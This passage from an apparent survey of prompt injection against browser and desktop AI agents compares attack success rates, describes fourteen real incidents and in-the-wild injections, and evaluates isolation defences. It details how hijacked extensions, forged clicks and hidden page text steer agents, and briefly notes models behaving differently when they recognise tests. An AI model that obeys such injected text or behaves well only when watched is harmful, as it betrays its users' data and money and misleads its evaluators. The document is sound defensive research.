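| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 32% |

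A model's rate against the original injections (first column) is a very poor predictor of its rate against adapted ones (second column). GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate against the original injections, about a quarter of Claude Sonnet 5's, but it was more than twice as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 to the adapted ones. Kimi K2 also had a very low rate against the original injections but was the most vulnerable of the seven models to the adapted ones. Comparing these models on a fixed list of attacks would have badly misled a buyer about which were safest.

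Adapted attacks succeeded more often when the agent only had to give a false or manipulated answer than when it had to change something, such as a file or a message. With Sonnet 5, they succeeded on 40.57% of tasks for answers and 7.90% for changes. With GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. This is somewhat reassuring, since such changes can be more harmful than a wrong answer, but a false answer about a medicine or a payment can also do harm.

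Tests of defences have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt to each of twelve well-known defences against prompt injection and related attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) summarises the result as a rise in attack success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%. The defences had looked strong because their developers had tested them against fixed attacks, and they failed in a similar way to browsers' script filters.

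Nasr and colleagues' result means that a low attack success rate in a fixed test is weak evidence of security, though it doesn't mean that every new model will fail 90% of the time. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that frontier models are still vulnerable to injections found by a group of cooperating agents. It also reports that most researchers withhold their adaptive attackers for fear of misuse, so others can't run the same attack on the next model. The one openly available attacker that could be rerun had a very low success rate even on older models, so a vendor that used only that attacker would learn little from an encouraging result.

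Anthropic includes adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty in its tests of browser and computer use, so its low attack success rates are more informative than results from a fixed list of attacks. The results would be even more useful if outsiders could repeat the tests with the same attackers and number of attempts.

An attacker can also make the failed attempts without targeting a victim. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the same agentic browser and observe its responses, which anyone with an account can do for many products. The final injection can then reach many people at once. If 10,000 agents read a page whose injection works 0.5% of the time, about 50 will follow it. *AgentCanary* (2026) similarly notes that moderate success rates add up as agents carry out more tasks.

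### From test results to harm

These tests cannot show how often real users are harmed. Each test starts with an agent reading a page that contains an attack, so it measures the chance of failure given an attack. Estimating harm also requires knowing how often agents encounter injections, how good those injections are, what the agents can access at the time, and whether a bank or the user stops the damage afterwards.

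*BrowseSafe++* partly answers the first two questions. Between September 2025 and September 2026, Perplexity's systems collected over a million distinct pages that its browser agent had read and that a classifier or a set of simple text rules had marked as suspicious. Three language models judged that 58,036 of them (5.3%) contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. Attackers are therefore already trying this on ordinary websites. The original injections succeeded on no more than 4% of tasks against any of the seven models, so most of these attackers don't seem to be adapting their text to a particular agent yet.

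The 5.3% is a share of suspicious pages, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues don't say how many pages the agent read in total. An agent's chance of meeting an injection is presumably much lower. The sample also leaves out any injection that both the classifier and the text rules missed. Those could be the most skilful, in which case real attacks would be more dangerous than the sample suggests.

The measured rate of successful attacks can change several-fold depending on how success is defined. An agent that begins to follow an attacker's instruction but doesn't finish will count as compromised in one study and safe in another. In a separate experiment, a language model judged whether agents had followed the injection while doing their task. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 5 followed injections on at least 19.74% of pages, compared with 2.05% of tasks when a program checked whether the attacker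 had fully achieved the goal. The two experiments used different samples and settings, so the definition doesn't account for the whole gap.

User reports would miss some successful injections too. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) examined successful injections that left no visible trace in the agent's final reply. This tended to happen when the agent carried out the attacker's instruction and then returned to the user's task. The user would receive the summary or booking they had asked for and have no reason to complain.

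Very capable models are also hard to test because they increasingly recognise tests and might be more careful when they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a substantive choice, in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, compared with 32% for Opus 5. These audits covered behaviour in general rather than prompt injection, and cheema objects that Anthropic hasn't published how much the awareness changes what the model does. A model might also recognise an injection test on an obviously artificial page and be more careful. Injections would then succeed more often in real use than in the test, but nobody has published an estimate of the difference.

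## Incidents and disclosures from agents in use

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how often real attackers target agents and how quickly vendors fix products already in use. This section covers cases in which one party's content steered an agent working for someone else, or in which data passed between parties through the agent. It leaves out criminals' use of agents as hacking tools, because those agents are doing what their own users want.

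The rule also excludes some attacks on people who use agents. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* describes how a malicious browser extension can show a fake AI sidebar in Comet or Atlas, intercept the user's questions and alter the answers. The attack deceives the user but doesn't steer the browser's own agent.

The cases prove very different things. "Demonstration" means researchers made an attack work on a shipped product. "In the wild" means somebody found real content written to steer other people's agents, whether or not any agent followed it. "Harm" means such content led a real user's agent to do something damaging.

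### Fourteen cases

The table lists the cases in the order they became public, with two at the end whose month is uncertain. "Unclear" in the last column means that the accounts discussed below lack the report date, the fix date or both.

| Public | Product | Boundary crossed | Closest browser class | Grade | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Stranger's email to company files | Cross-site scripting | Demonstration | Unclear |
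| August 2025 | Comet | Forum comment to email address and passcode | Cross-site scripting | Demonstration | Unclear |
| December 2025 | AI advertisement reviewers | Scam page to the reviewer's verdict | None close | In the wild | No single product |
| March 2026 | Chrome with Gemini (GlicJack) | Extension to files, camera and microphone | Cross-site scripting | Demonstration | Unclear, but fixed before publication |
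| March 2026 | Claude for Chrome (ShadowPrompt) | Any website to the user's accounts | Cross-site scripting | Demonstration | 20 days, and 55 for a second flaw |
| April 2026 | Various agents | Ten web pages to money, files and keys | Request forgery | In the wild | No single product |
| May 2026 | Claude for Chrome (ClaudeBleed) | Extension to email and files | Missing sender check | Demonstration | Partial fix within weeks |
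| June 2026 | Atlas, Comet and others (BioShocking) | Attacker's content to credentials | Same-origin policy bypass | Demonstration | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Claude for Chrome | Extension to email, documents and calendar | Request forgery | Demonstration | Unfixed after 54 days |
| September 2026 | Comet, Edge, Opera Neon, Claude for Chrome (BragJack) | Extension to control of the agent | Cross-site scripting | Demonstration | Unclear, but Edge fixed before publication |
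| November 2026 | Claude Desktop, through Dispatch | Extension to code on the user's computer | Cross-site scripting | Demonstration | Unfixed after almost six months |
| December 2026 | Agents using Alibaba Cloud's tool | Cloud service to the user's local details | None close | In the wild | Change promised within days |
| 2026 | Coding and research agents | Fake websites to payments and recommendations | Request forgery | In the wild | No single product |
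| 2025 or 2026 | Agentic browsers | Extension listing to installed malware | Silent software installation | Harm | Unclear |

The two oldest cases have the same data flow as stored cross-site scripting, in which a stranger puts content in a place the reader trusts and that content acts with the reader's authority. In EchoLeak, according to Hive Security, an attacker could send an email that worked even if the recipient never opened it. When Copilot later summarised the mailbox, it would send files from the company's storage and chat services to the attacker. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that the browser maker Brave hid instructions for Comet in a Reddit comment. Comet read the page and extracted the user's email address and a one-time passcode.

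The later demonstrations came close together. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that LayerX, a browser security company, got several AI browsers to leak credentials in June 2026. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had compromised agents within about ten days. One team found the Claude for Chrome flaw in the table's July row, and another corrupted an agent's memory.

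Only the last case in the table reaches the grade of harm, and only barely. Microsoft investigated malicious extensions that imitated popular AI assistants and saw agentic browsers download them without the user's explicit approval, which it attributes to the extensions' convincing names and descriptions. Text written by a real attacker therefore seems to have led real agents to install malware. It isn't known how many users this affected, or what they lost because an agent rather than a person chose the extension.

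### Repeated repairs to Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension has the most detailed repair history of these products. In its first case, ShadowPrompt, the extension's trust boundary was too wide because it accepted prompts from any subdomain of claude.ai (The Hacker News, 2026). One subdomain hosted another company's CAPTCHA (a test that tells people from bots), and the CAPTCHA had a cross-site scripting hole, an ordinary website flaw. An attacker's website could use the hole to run a script on that subdomain, and the extension treated the script's prompt as the user's own.

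Koi, the security company that discovered ShadowPrompt, says an attacker could have read the user's Google Drive and sent emails in the user's name without the user clicking anything. Barth had advised against relying on registered domains alone, and in this case one weak subdomain was enough to expose the whole extension.

Anthropic received the report on 26 December 2025, according to BeyondMachines. Penligent, which cites Koi's timeline, dates Anthropic's repair to 15 January 2026 and the CAPTCHA maker's to 19 February. Both repairs were quick compared with those for the browser classes, but they left other routes into the extension open.

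In late April, LayerX found another route into Claude's Chrome extension, which it named ClaudeBleed. The extension accepted messages from anything running on claude.ai without checking which script sent them. Other browser extensions can add scripts to web pages, so any of them could give Claude orders, as CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reported. The rogue extension needed no special permissions, and Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data* lists stealing private files and sending email among the results.

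Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) calls this a real improvement because an attacker could no longer write Claude's prompt. However, three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. On 21 May, Manifold Security reported that another extension could still start these tasks by faking a click. Browsers mark each click as real or script-made, but Claude for Chrome did not check the mark. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran immediately.

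Manifold said one line of code would reject the fake clicks. Anthropic closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. It said the ClaudeBleed report "remains open pending a complete fix", but it had marked its internal report on that fix as resolved before 9 June. In July, The Hacker News unpacked the extension's current version, eight releases after the one Manifold had tested, and found the same weakness. Changing the model made no difference because the flaw was in the extension.

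A related flaw with a worse outcome affected Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on the user's computer. Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). In a test by the company Forever Security, a browser extension used that session to have Claude install a software package, which then ran code on the computer. Claude did not install the unfamiliar package at first, but it did after another message that seemed to come from the user.

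Claude Desktop also asked for approval before acting. The approval buttons appeared on the web page that the extension controlled, so the extension could press them itself. Asking the user to confirm an action is a common safeguard for agents, but it fails if the attacker can give the confirmation.

Forever Security reported the Dispatch flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later, then closed the report as a duplicate of something it had found internally. In October, Anthropic told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. The flaw still worked in early November, when Dispatch was closed to new users but some existing users could keep it "for now". The researchers say that two other Claude features have the same design, but they have not published a test of either. If they are right, this class of flaw will remain after Dispatch is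 retired.

These flaws are less alarming than ShadowPrompt in that the user must already have a malicious or compromised extension that can run scripts on claude.ai, and such an extension can do damage without any agent. But through Claude, an extension that controlled one website could gain access to the user's email in one case and to the whole computer in another.

### One weakness in five products

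Forever Security found a similar weakness in products from five companies. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), each product has a part inside the browser that can see the screen or take actions, while the model runs on the vendor's servers. That part carries out commands from one trusted web page, such as Google's Gemini page in Chrome. An extension can't normally command the browser, but it can alter web pages, so Forever Security's extension altered the trusted page and sent commands through it.

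The damage depended on what each vendor had allowed its assistant to do. In Chrome, the extension could read local files and turn on the camera and microphone, but not control the agent. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome, it could control the agent but not read files directly. Comet was the worst case because the extension could do both, and also take screenshots and see the user's browsing history. Perplexity had built Comet around its agent and given it broad powers.

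Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in early January 2026, and the researcher, Gal Weizman, published the details in March. Each fix protects only one browser, and the same idea then worked on the other four products. Microsoft fixed Edge on 2 July, but the status of the other three is less clear. Lee and colleagues' attack used a hijacked renderer instead of an extension, but it exploited the same weakness of accepting commands without properly checking who sent them.

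Software can make that check reliably, so I expect ordinary engineering to reduce this weakness. The Reddit comment attack that worked on Comet is harder to prevent, because Comet was supposed to read the page. Google's Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that companies can't solve injection through content once and move on.

### A cloud provider that questioned its customers' agents

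The most recent case involves an established company, Alibaba Cloud. In early December 2026, a developer using its command-line tool through an AI agent began to receive errors after about an hour of normal work. Some contained a long request in English for the agent to provide the computer's login name, an email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, tools and operating instructions. The cloud service needed none of this information to answer the developer's queries. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) is based on the developer's posts and the company's reply.

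The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and confirmed that the replies came through Alibaba Cloud's certified connection. These checks were run on only one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result. But the company then confirmed that it had sent such prompts. It said they were a defence against suspected automated abuse and that the agent's rapid requests had triggered them. It promised to stop sending such countermeasures as prompts and to use them only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use.

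The developer did not supply the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The company's explanation is also incomplete, since the prompt came back even for a single request that included the tool's identifier.

An origin check would not have stopped these prompts, because the agent had contacted Alibaba Cloud on purpose and the reply came from there. Unlike a website's script, an agent running on a developer's computer can often read the user's files, so a service it legitimately contacts can request data that the service doesn't need.

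### Injected text on the open web

Many other websites contain instructions aimed at visiting agents. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) report the largest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 public crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches and removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed the subject, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

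Website operators placed 80.6% of these injections. Only 1.8% came from users' comments and posts, the route Brave used in its attack on Comet. Adding two more search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table groups them by apparent purpose. The shares add up to more than 100% because some injections have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the agent or its output | 8,894 | 57.8% |
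| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Overriding instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

Most of the disruptive injections are meant to fill the output of automated scrapers with nonsense, which is a nuisance to whoever runs the scraper but usually not dangerous. Another 157 contain destructive commands. Together with the injections aimed at promotion or theft, these make up at most 11% of the total. The harmless share is therefore probably large, but it can't be calculated exactly because some of the injections without a clear aim may be malicious.

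The injections were also fairly weak. When Khodayari and colleagues tested the pages on 13 models, the highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. The success rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact.

Google scanned the same public archive and reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. Most of the injections it found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to improve a business's ranking or keep agents away. A few were meant to steal data, but the example Google gives was a website author's experiment. Google reported that the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it didn't publish the share of injections in each group, so it's hard to know how much weight to give that increase.

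Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a more hostile mix of instructions in March 2026. Only 28.6% of its detections were meant to produce irrelevant output, while 14.2% called for destroying data and 6.2% for unauthorised payments. Part of the difference is in how the two companies label instructions. Unit 42 classes an instruction to delete a database as critical because of the damage it would do if an agent obeyed. Google found similar instructions to delete a user's files and judged them unlikely to succeed, more like pranks than attacks. Unit 42 also drew on its own security monitoring, which may pick up more malicious websites than a general crawl.

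In December 2025, Unit 42 reported one plainly criminal page, a scam advertisement for "military" glasses. It contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Nobody has confirmed that any AI reviewer approved it.

All these searches can miss careful attackers. Google and Khodayari et al. both started from known phrases, so they would miss injections worded in new ways. The public archive also leaves out pages behind a login and most social media. Perplexity's collection of injected pages, taken from pages its agent had read, is about five times as large as what Khodayari et al. found across their three sources. The low rate in the archive may therefore understate what agents encounter.

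### Criminal interest

A few live attacks were clearly meant to make money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. In one, attackers used a fake documentation page to instruct coding agents to buy a $3 licence with cryptocurrency. In the other, they copied a cryptocurrency service's website to try to make agents recommend the copy as the real one. The attackers also pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents would find them.

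Zscaler tested its own agent on these websites with 26 different models, and the agent made the payment with four of them. Two models classified the copied service as legitimate, but neither did when Zscaler also gave them the real website for comparison. These tests show that the attacks could work, but not that any customer's agent paid.

Another security company, Forcepoint, found the ten pages in the table's April row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists the attackers' aims, including financial fraud, data destruction and theft of the secret keys that programs use to log in to services. Forcepoint's researcher points out that the danger grows with the agent's privileges, and that an assistant that can only summarise pages is a low risk.

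Criminals can also buy tools for prompt injection. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described advertisements on closed forums for programs that put injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month. Calendar invitations are a particular concern because some calendars add them automatically, so an agent may read one that the user never accepted.

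Proofpoint had not yet seen criminals use hidden injections regularly or at scale. It suspects criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. If so, the scarcity of confirmed harm is weak evidence that agents are safe, since attacks could increase when agents become more common or people become harder to fool.

### Which browser classes have returned

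Cross-site scripting has the clearest counterpart, which accounts for six of the fourteen cases, and the ShadowPrompt attack used cross-site scripting itself. Request forgery has also returned, in fake clicks and in pages that try to make an agent spend its user's money. ClaudeBleed involved the same missing sender check that Stock and colleagues found in websites' use of postMessage.

Clickjacking has only a partial counterpart in the agent cases. In the Dispatch test, the attacker's script gave the approval, which made it meaningless, but nobody tricked the user into making a real click. The fake sidebars also misuse the interface, but they don't meet the inclusion rule.

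None of the fourteen cases resembles DNS rebinding, Spectre or visited-link leaks. Forever Security's extension could obtain Comet's browsing history, but it used the assistant's own access rather than inferring the history from link colours or timing. Researchers have probably had little reason to look for such indirect leaks while they could get data from agents more directly. These kinds of attack could still appear once vendors close the easier routes, much as attacks on Chrome's rendering engine became more common when plug-ins disappeared.

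The advertisement reviewer and Alibaba Cloud cases do not closely match any class of browser isolation failure. In both cases, the agent read content from the party it meant to read and crossed no origin boundary to reach it.

### How disclosure habits affect the table

The table lists only what people chose to publish, so it's a poor guide to which products are safest. Anthropic's products appear in five of the fourteen rows. This may partly reflect weak boundaries, but it may also reflect that anyone can download a browser extension and inspect its code, as The Hacker News did. A vendor can change an assistant that runs on its own servers without outsiders noticing. The table also omits the products that Trail of Bits left unnamed.

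A list based on official vulnerability records would be even shorter. Of the five products in Forever Security's research, only Chrome and Edge received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome rest on Forever Security's own account. Bounties ranged from $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet to $600 for Claude for Chrome, and the difference may affect which products researchers examine next.

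Nine of the fourteen cases are demonstrations, most of them by companies that sell security products. The attacks worked, but these companies have more reason to publish dramatic results than failed attempts, so successful attacks are overrepresented. Actual harm is underreported, because users may not notice it and a vendor that finds it in its logs has little reason to announce it.

The rows also aren't independent. ClaudeBleed and the fake clicks both relied on the same trust in claude.ai, and Forever Security used one idea on five products. Counting rows would exaggerate the number of separate weaknesses, and dividing the same research into rows differently would change the total.

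The record has less data on repair times than on anything else. Only ShadowPrompt has both a report date and a completed fix, so there is no meaningful average. Researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, which hides some slow repairs, but they may publish early if a vendor refuses to act. Even a reliable average would measure how long vendors take to close single routes, not the hardening lag of the whole class.

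## Designs that enforce isolation outside the model

Training makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions, and patches close individual routes of attack, but an attacker can still reword the instructions until they work. Several research groups therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow them, and surround it with ordinary software that limits what it can read, where it can send data and what it can do with the user's accounts. These designs, most of them prototypes, blocked nearly all the attacks in their developers' tests, but many need information about web pages that websites don't yet provide.

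### Labels that travel with the data

Many of the designs use information-flow control, a method that Dorothy Denning described in 1976. Software labels each piece of data according to its source, carries the labels over when it combines data, and checks them before it allows an action. The check doesn't depend on the data's content, so rewording an injection has no effect on it.

Agents need an integrity label, which records whether somebody trustworthy vouches for the data, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. *SPIDES*, published in October 2026, gives the example of a shop's page with a price, a saved card number and a customer's review. The shop vouches for the price, and anyone may read it. The shop also vouches for the card number, but only the user and the shop may read that. The review is public, and nobody vouches for it.

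Once a model has read several items, the software can't determine which of them influenced its next step, so it treats them all as influences. The model's context, meaning everything it has read so far, has an integrity label *I* and a set of permitted readers *R*. When the model reads a new item with labels *I′* and *R′*, the context stays trusted only if both *I* and *I′* are trusted, and its permitted readers become *R* ∩ *R′*, those who may read both. A model that has read all three items on the shop's page has an untrusted context that only the user and the shop may read.

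SPIDES then applies two tests:

- **Trusted action:** nothing untrusted is in the context or in the data that the agent is about to use.
- **Permitted flow:** the destination is among the permitted readers of everything in the context and in the message.

An action that could use the user's account, such as placing an order, must pass the first test. An action that only sends data needs to pass only one of the two tests. After reading the review, the agent could still type the card number into the shop's own form but not into an attacker's form, and it could not submit the order without the user's approval.

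An agent would be impractical if a single review could block every purchase, so SPIDES hides untrusted or private text from the model behind numbered placeholders. The model can request the text, but its context then carries the text's labels for the rest of the task.

### What such a guarantee covers

SPIDES guarantees that, without the user's approval, untrusted text can't influence an action on the user's account and an attacker can't cause private data to reach an origin outside the list of permitted readers. Both guarantees hold even if the attacker controls everything the model writes after reading untrusted text. A result of no successful attacks is stronger evidence of security for SPIDES than Anthropic's zero in 129 browser scenarios, because the rules already imply that result and the test mainly checks that the program follows them.

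The guarantee doesn't cover the model's own mistakes. Sending data is allowed if either test is passed, so a model with a trusted context could send a card number to the wrong company. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that answers are true, because the agent may report false, untrusted text to the user.

SPIDES also assumes that the labels are correct and that the user has accounts only on sites from a trusted list, since it treats everything on other sites as public. The trusted sites must be free of cross-site scripting, because an injected script could change the labels. This is a strong assumption, since there is still no default defence against cross-site scripting. The user also has to recognise which requests for approval are safe.

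### A travel booking under Trail of Bits' rule

Trail of Bits proposed a much simpler rule that needs no labels from websites. The software keeps a list of the origins whose pages or files have entered the conversation. While the list is empty, the agent may contact any site. With one origin on the list, it may contact only that origin, and with two or more it may contact none.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. The list is empty, so the agent can open the airline's website, which puts the airline on the list. The agent can then choose and pay for a flight, but the rule stops it from opening the hotel's website. If the user had attached pages from both companies at the start, the agent could not have contacted either.

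The same rule stops a malicious page from using the agent to steal data from another site. Suppose the agent first reads a travel blog with an injection that tells it to fetch the user's passport number from the airline and send it to the blog's owner. The blog is the only origin on the list, so the agent can't open the airline account. If the airline's page was already in the conversation, the list has two origins, so the agent can't send the passport number out. This would have prevented the cross-site theft that Trail of Bits demonstrated.

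In both the theft and the hotel booking, the agent reads one site and then contacts another, and the rule has no information about which of the two the user wanted. Trail of Bits would also allow web searches only while the list is empty, and would count each search as adding several origins. Taken literally, these rules would let an agent search for hotels but not open any of the results. Each attached file also counts as an origin, so attaching a PDF itinerary would keep the agent off the web altogether.

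The rule is also too loose in one respect. In the Instagram attack, the hostile message and the private data were on the same site, which the rule would still let the agent contact. Trail of Bits notes that the data could have left through Instagram's own chat. It presents the rule as an idea that needs more research and reports no tests of it. For the short term, it suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins, which would prevent most of these thefts but also most of the tasks people want agents to do.

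### CaMeL and FIDES

In April 2023, Willison suggested dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model processes that text but can't use tools. The privileged model refers to the text by a variable name, so it can have the software put "the address from message 3" into a form without receiving the address.

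CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, combine this division with information-flow control. CaMeL makes its plan from the user's request before untrusted data can influence it, and software then tracks the data through each step. A hostile email might change the wording of a reply, but it can't add a bank transfer to the plan. FIDES relies more on labels that software can derive from metadata. For an email, the integrity label depends on whether the header shows a genuine sender, and the list of permitted readers comes from the recipients in the header.

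Both designs rely on tools with known effects, such as one that sends an email. As *SPIDES* explains, browsers don't provide such tools. An agent in a browser has a general click action, which may follow a link or delete an account, depending on the page. The page also has nothing like an email header to show which paragraphs came from the site and which from a stranger. The designs made for browsers differ mainly in how they handle these two gaps.

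### Checking what the browser sends

ceLLMate ignores the clicks and checks the requests that result from them. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, observe that a click at a given point on the screen could mean anything, but that the request it sends to the website's server usually has a definite meaning, such as "place order". Each website would publish an "agent sitemap" that lists these requests and what they do. Site owners or other trusted parties would then write policies, for instance that an agent may place an order only if the total is below a limit. A counter can restrict the agent to one such order, because otherwise it could get around a $50 limit by placing two orders for $49.

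When the user gives the agent a task, a language model chooses the sites and policies the task needs, and the user confirms them. The browser then refuses any request they don't allow. The model chooses before it sees any web page, so an injection in a page can't influence the choice.

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate on GitLab, a website for storing and sharing code. They assumed an attacker had complete control of the agent and ran twelve scripts that attempted attacks such as deleting a project. ceLLMate blocked all twelve, but every attack needed an action outside the task's policy, which allowed only reading and writing about reported problems. An agent with permission to comment could still post something harmful.

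### Asking before data changes sites

SOPGuard, by Wang and colleagues, labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin, and if they differ it asks the user. It reduced the violation rate on SOPBench, their test of leaks between origins, to zero.

Text is hard to trace to its source after the agent has summarised or combined several sources. SOPGuard has the model identify the sources, because labelling the text with every page in the history would mean asking the user far too often. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 listed nearly the same sources as human annotators (an average overlap of at least 0.955 out of 1), but the check now depends partly on the model's judgement. When Wang and colleagues tested injections that also told the model to give the wrong source, the violation rate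 rose only slightly, though they acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

None of the five injection detectors tested did well at both catching injections and avoiding false alarms. WebSentinel missed almost no injections but flagged 6 to 44% of clean pages, depending on the type of site. BrowseSafe missed 41 to 64% of the pages with injections. Browsers' script filters made the same two kinds of error.

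### Hiding strangers' text from the planner

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, UCM, that replaces reviews, comments and other outside text with placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can ask a quarantined model about the hidden text, but that model can reply only with a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, so its answers can't carry instructions.

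A wrong answer from the quarantined model can still make the agent act on the wrong thing, even though the agent's plan is unchanged. Suppose the user wants to invite a colleague to a particular project, and the agent asks the quarantined model whether each hidden project name is the right one. An attacker who can make the model answer "yes" for a different project will get the colleague invited to that project instead.

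Some tasks also need text outside the permitted answers, such as the name of a project's main contributor. For these cases on GitLab, Nikolić and colleagues let the quarantined model return free text if the user approved it, which restored the agent's full success rate.

INTACT, by Iqbal, shows the planning model one element of the page at a time. The software ties each proposed action to the element that prompted it, so the text of an advertisement can't make the agent press the shop's checkout button. It also checks that the element is capable of the action. The user has to approve any action on an element that a third party created. INTACT identifies who created each element by monitoring the page's scripts, so site owners don't have to label anything. But it trusts what the site's own server delivers, and it covers only attacks within one page.

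SPIDES also hides text from the planner, but its quarantined model can return free text, which is hidden behind its own placeholder. Its developers tested the design on 28 linked websites they built, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that the attacker controlled the model whenever it read untrusted text.

| Design | Attack test | Attacks that got through | Effect on ordinary tasks | Added cost |
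|---|---|---|---|---|
| ceLLMate | 12 scripted attacks on GitLab | None | Not measured across websites | Pages 7 to 15% slower |
| SOPGuard | SOPBench | None | No detectable loss | 2 to 6% more time |
| UCM | 12 strengthened attacks on GitLab | None | Little loss, except where tasks needed free text | Model costs 5 to 84% higher |
| INTACT | Attacks on 1,091 real pages | 12.8%, all as requests for approval | Disrupted 3.7% of tasks | More time |
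| SPIDES | 56 attacks on 28 test websites | None | 67 to 86% of tasks completed | Model costs about doubled |

The zeros in the table aren't equivalent, because each group chose attacks that fit its own idea of the problem. In the SPIDES evaluation, which ran the other designs on its own websites, 53 to 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. About half of the attacks took place within one site, which SOPGuard was not meant to stop. UCM let through 5 to 7% of attacks, all of which supplied false data. It also completed only about 43 to 68% of the tasks, although its own tests had shown little loss in task completion. Part of this difference is probably due to the comparison leaving out UCM's option of user-approved text.

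SPIDES itself caused a moderate loss in task completion. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of tasks completed fell from about 91% without any defence to 86%, and with GPT-5.6 Terra it fell from 88% to 77%. With Claude Opus 5.5 it rose, because the model's safety filters had refused some tasks that involved passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid part of that text. A bank could accept these losses, but a vendor might not if its competitor does without the defence. The test websites were artificial and had perfect labels.

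### Who writes the labels

ceLLMate and the main forms of UCM and SPIDES rely on website owners to describe their own pages, since the owners know best which parts contain strangers' text. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules per website to mark all the untrusted regions of GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com, which seems a reasonable amount of work for a large company.

I doubt that most websites would label their content, because most still don't have a Content Security Policy, which also depends on owners to state what they trust. *SPIDES* compares its labels to the descriptions that websites already provide for blind users' screen readers. But a missing label on one of SPIDES' trusted sites would do more harm than a missing description, because the software treats anything unlabelled there as trusted and public. If a site forgot to label its comments, the software would give them the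 same authority as the site's own content.

Nikolić and colleagues measured the effect of one such mistake on GitLab. When they marked the text containing the injection as trusted, the attack success rate rose from zero to 6%, compared with 17% with no defence and 8% with a simple warning to the model. Twelve attacks are too few to rank the three nonzero rates, but the guarantee clearly no longer held.

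A language model can write the labels when a website's owner doesn't. Nikolić and colleagues removed all the text from pages so that injections couldn't influence the labelling, then had the model judge by the page's structure. The model missed none of the kinds of untrusted content on Reddit, about 6% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. This would help websites that don't label their content, but it doesn't guarantee that all untrusted content is labelled.

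Iqbal adds that owners can't label everything, because outside companies' scripts keep adding content after the page has loaded. INTACT handles this content better because it watches the scripts. But INTACT would treat a user's comment that arrives from the site's own server as the site's own text, while an owner's label can mark it as a user's, so a browser would probably need both methods.

### Who chooses the permitted sites

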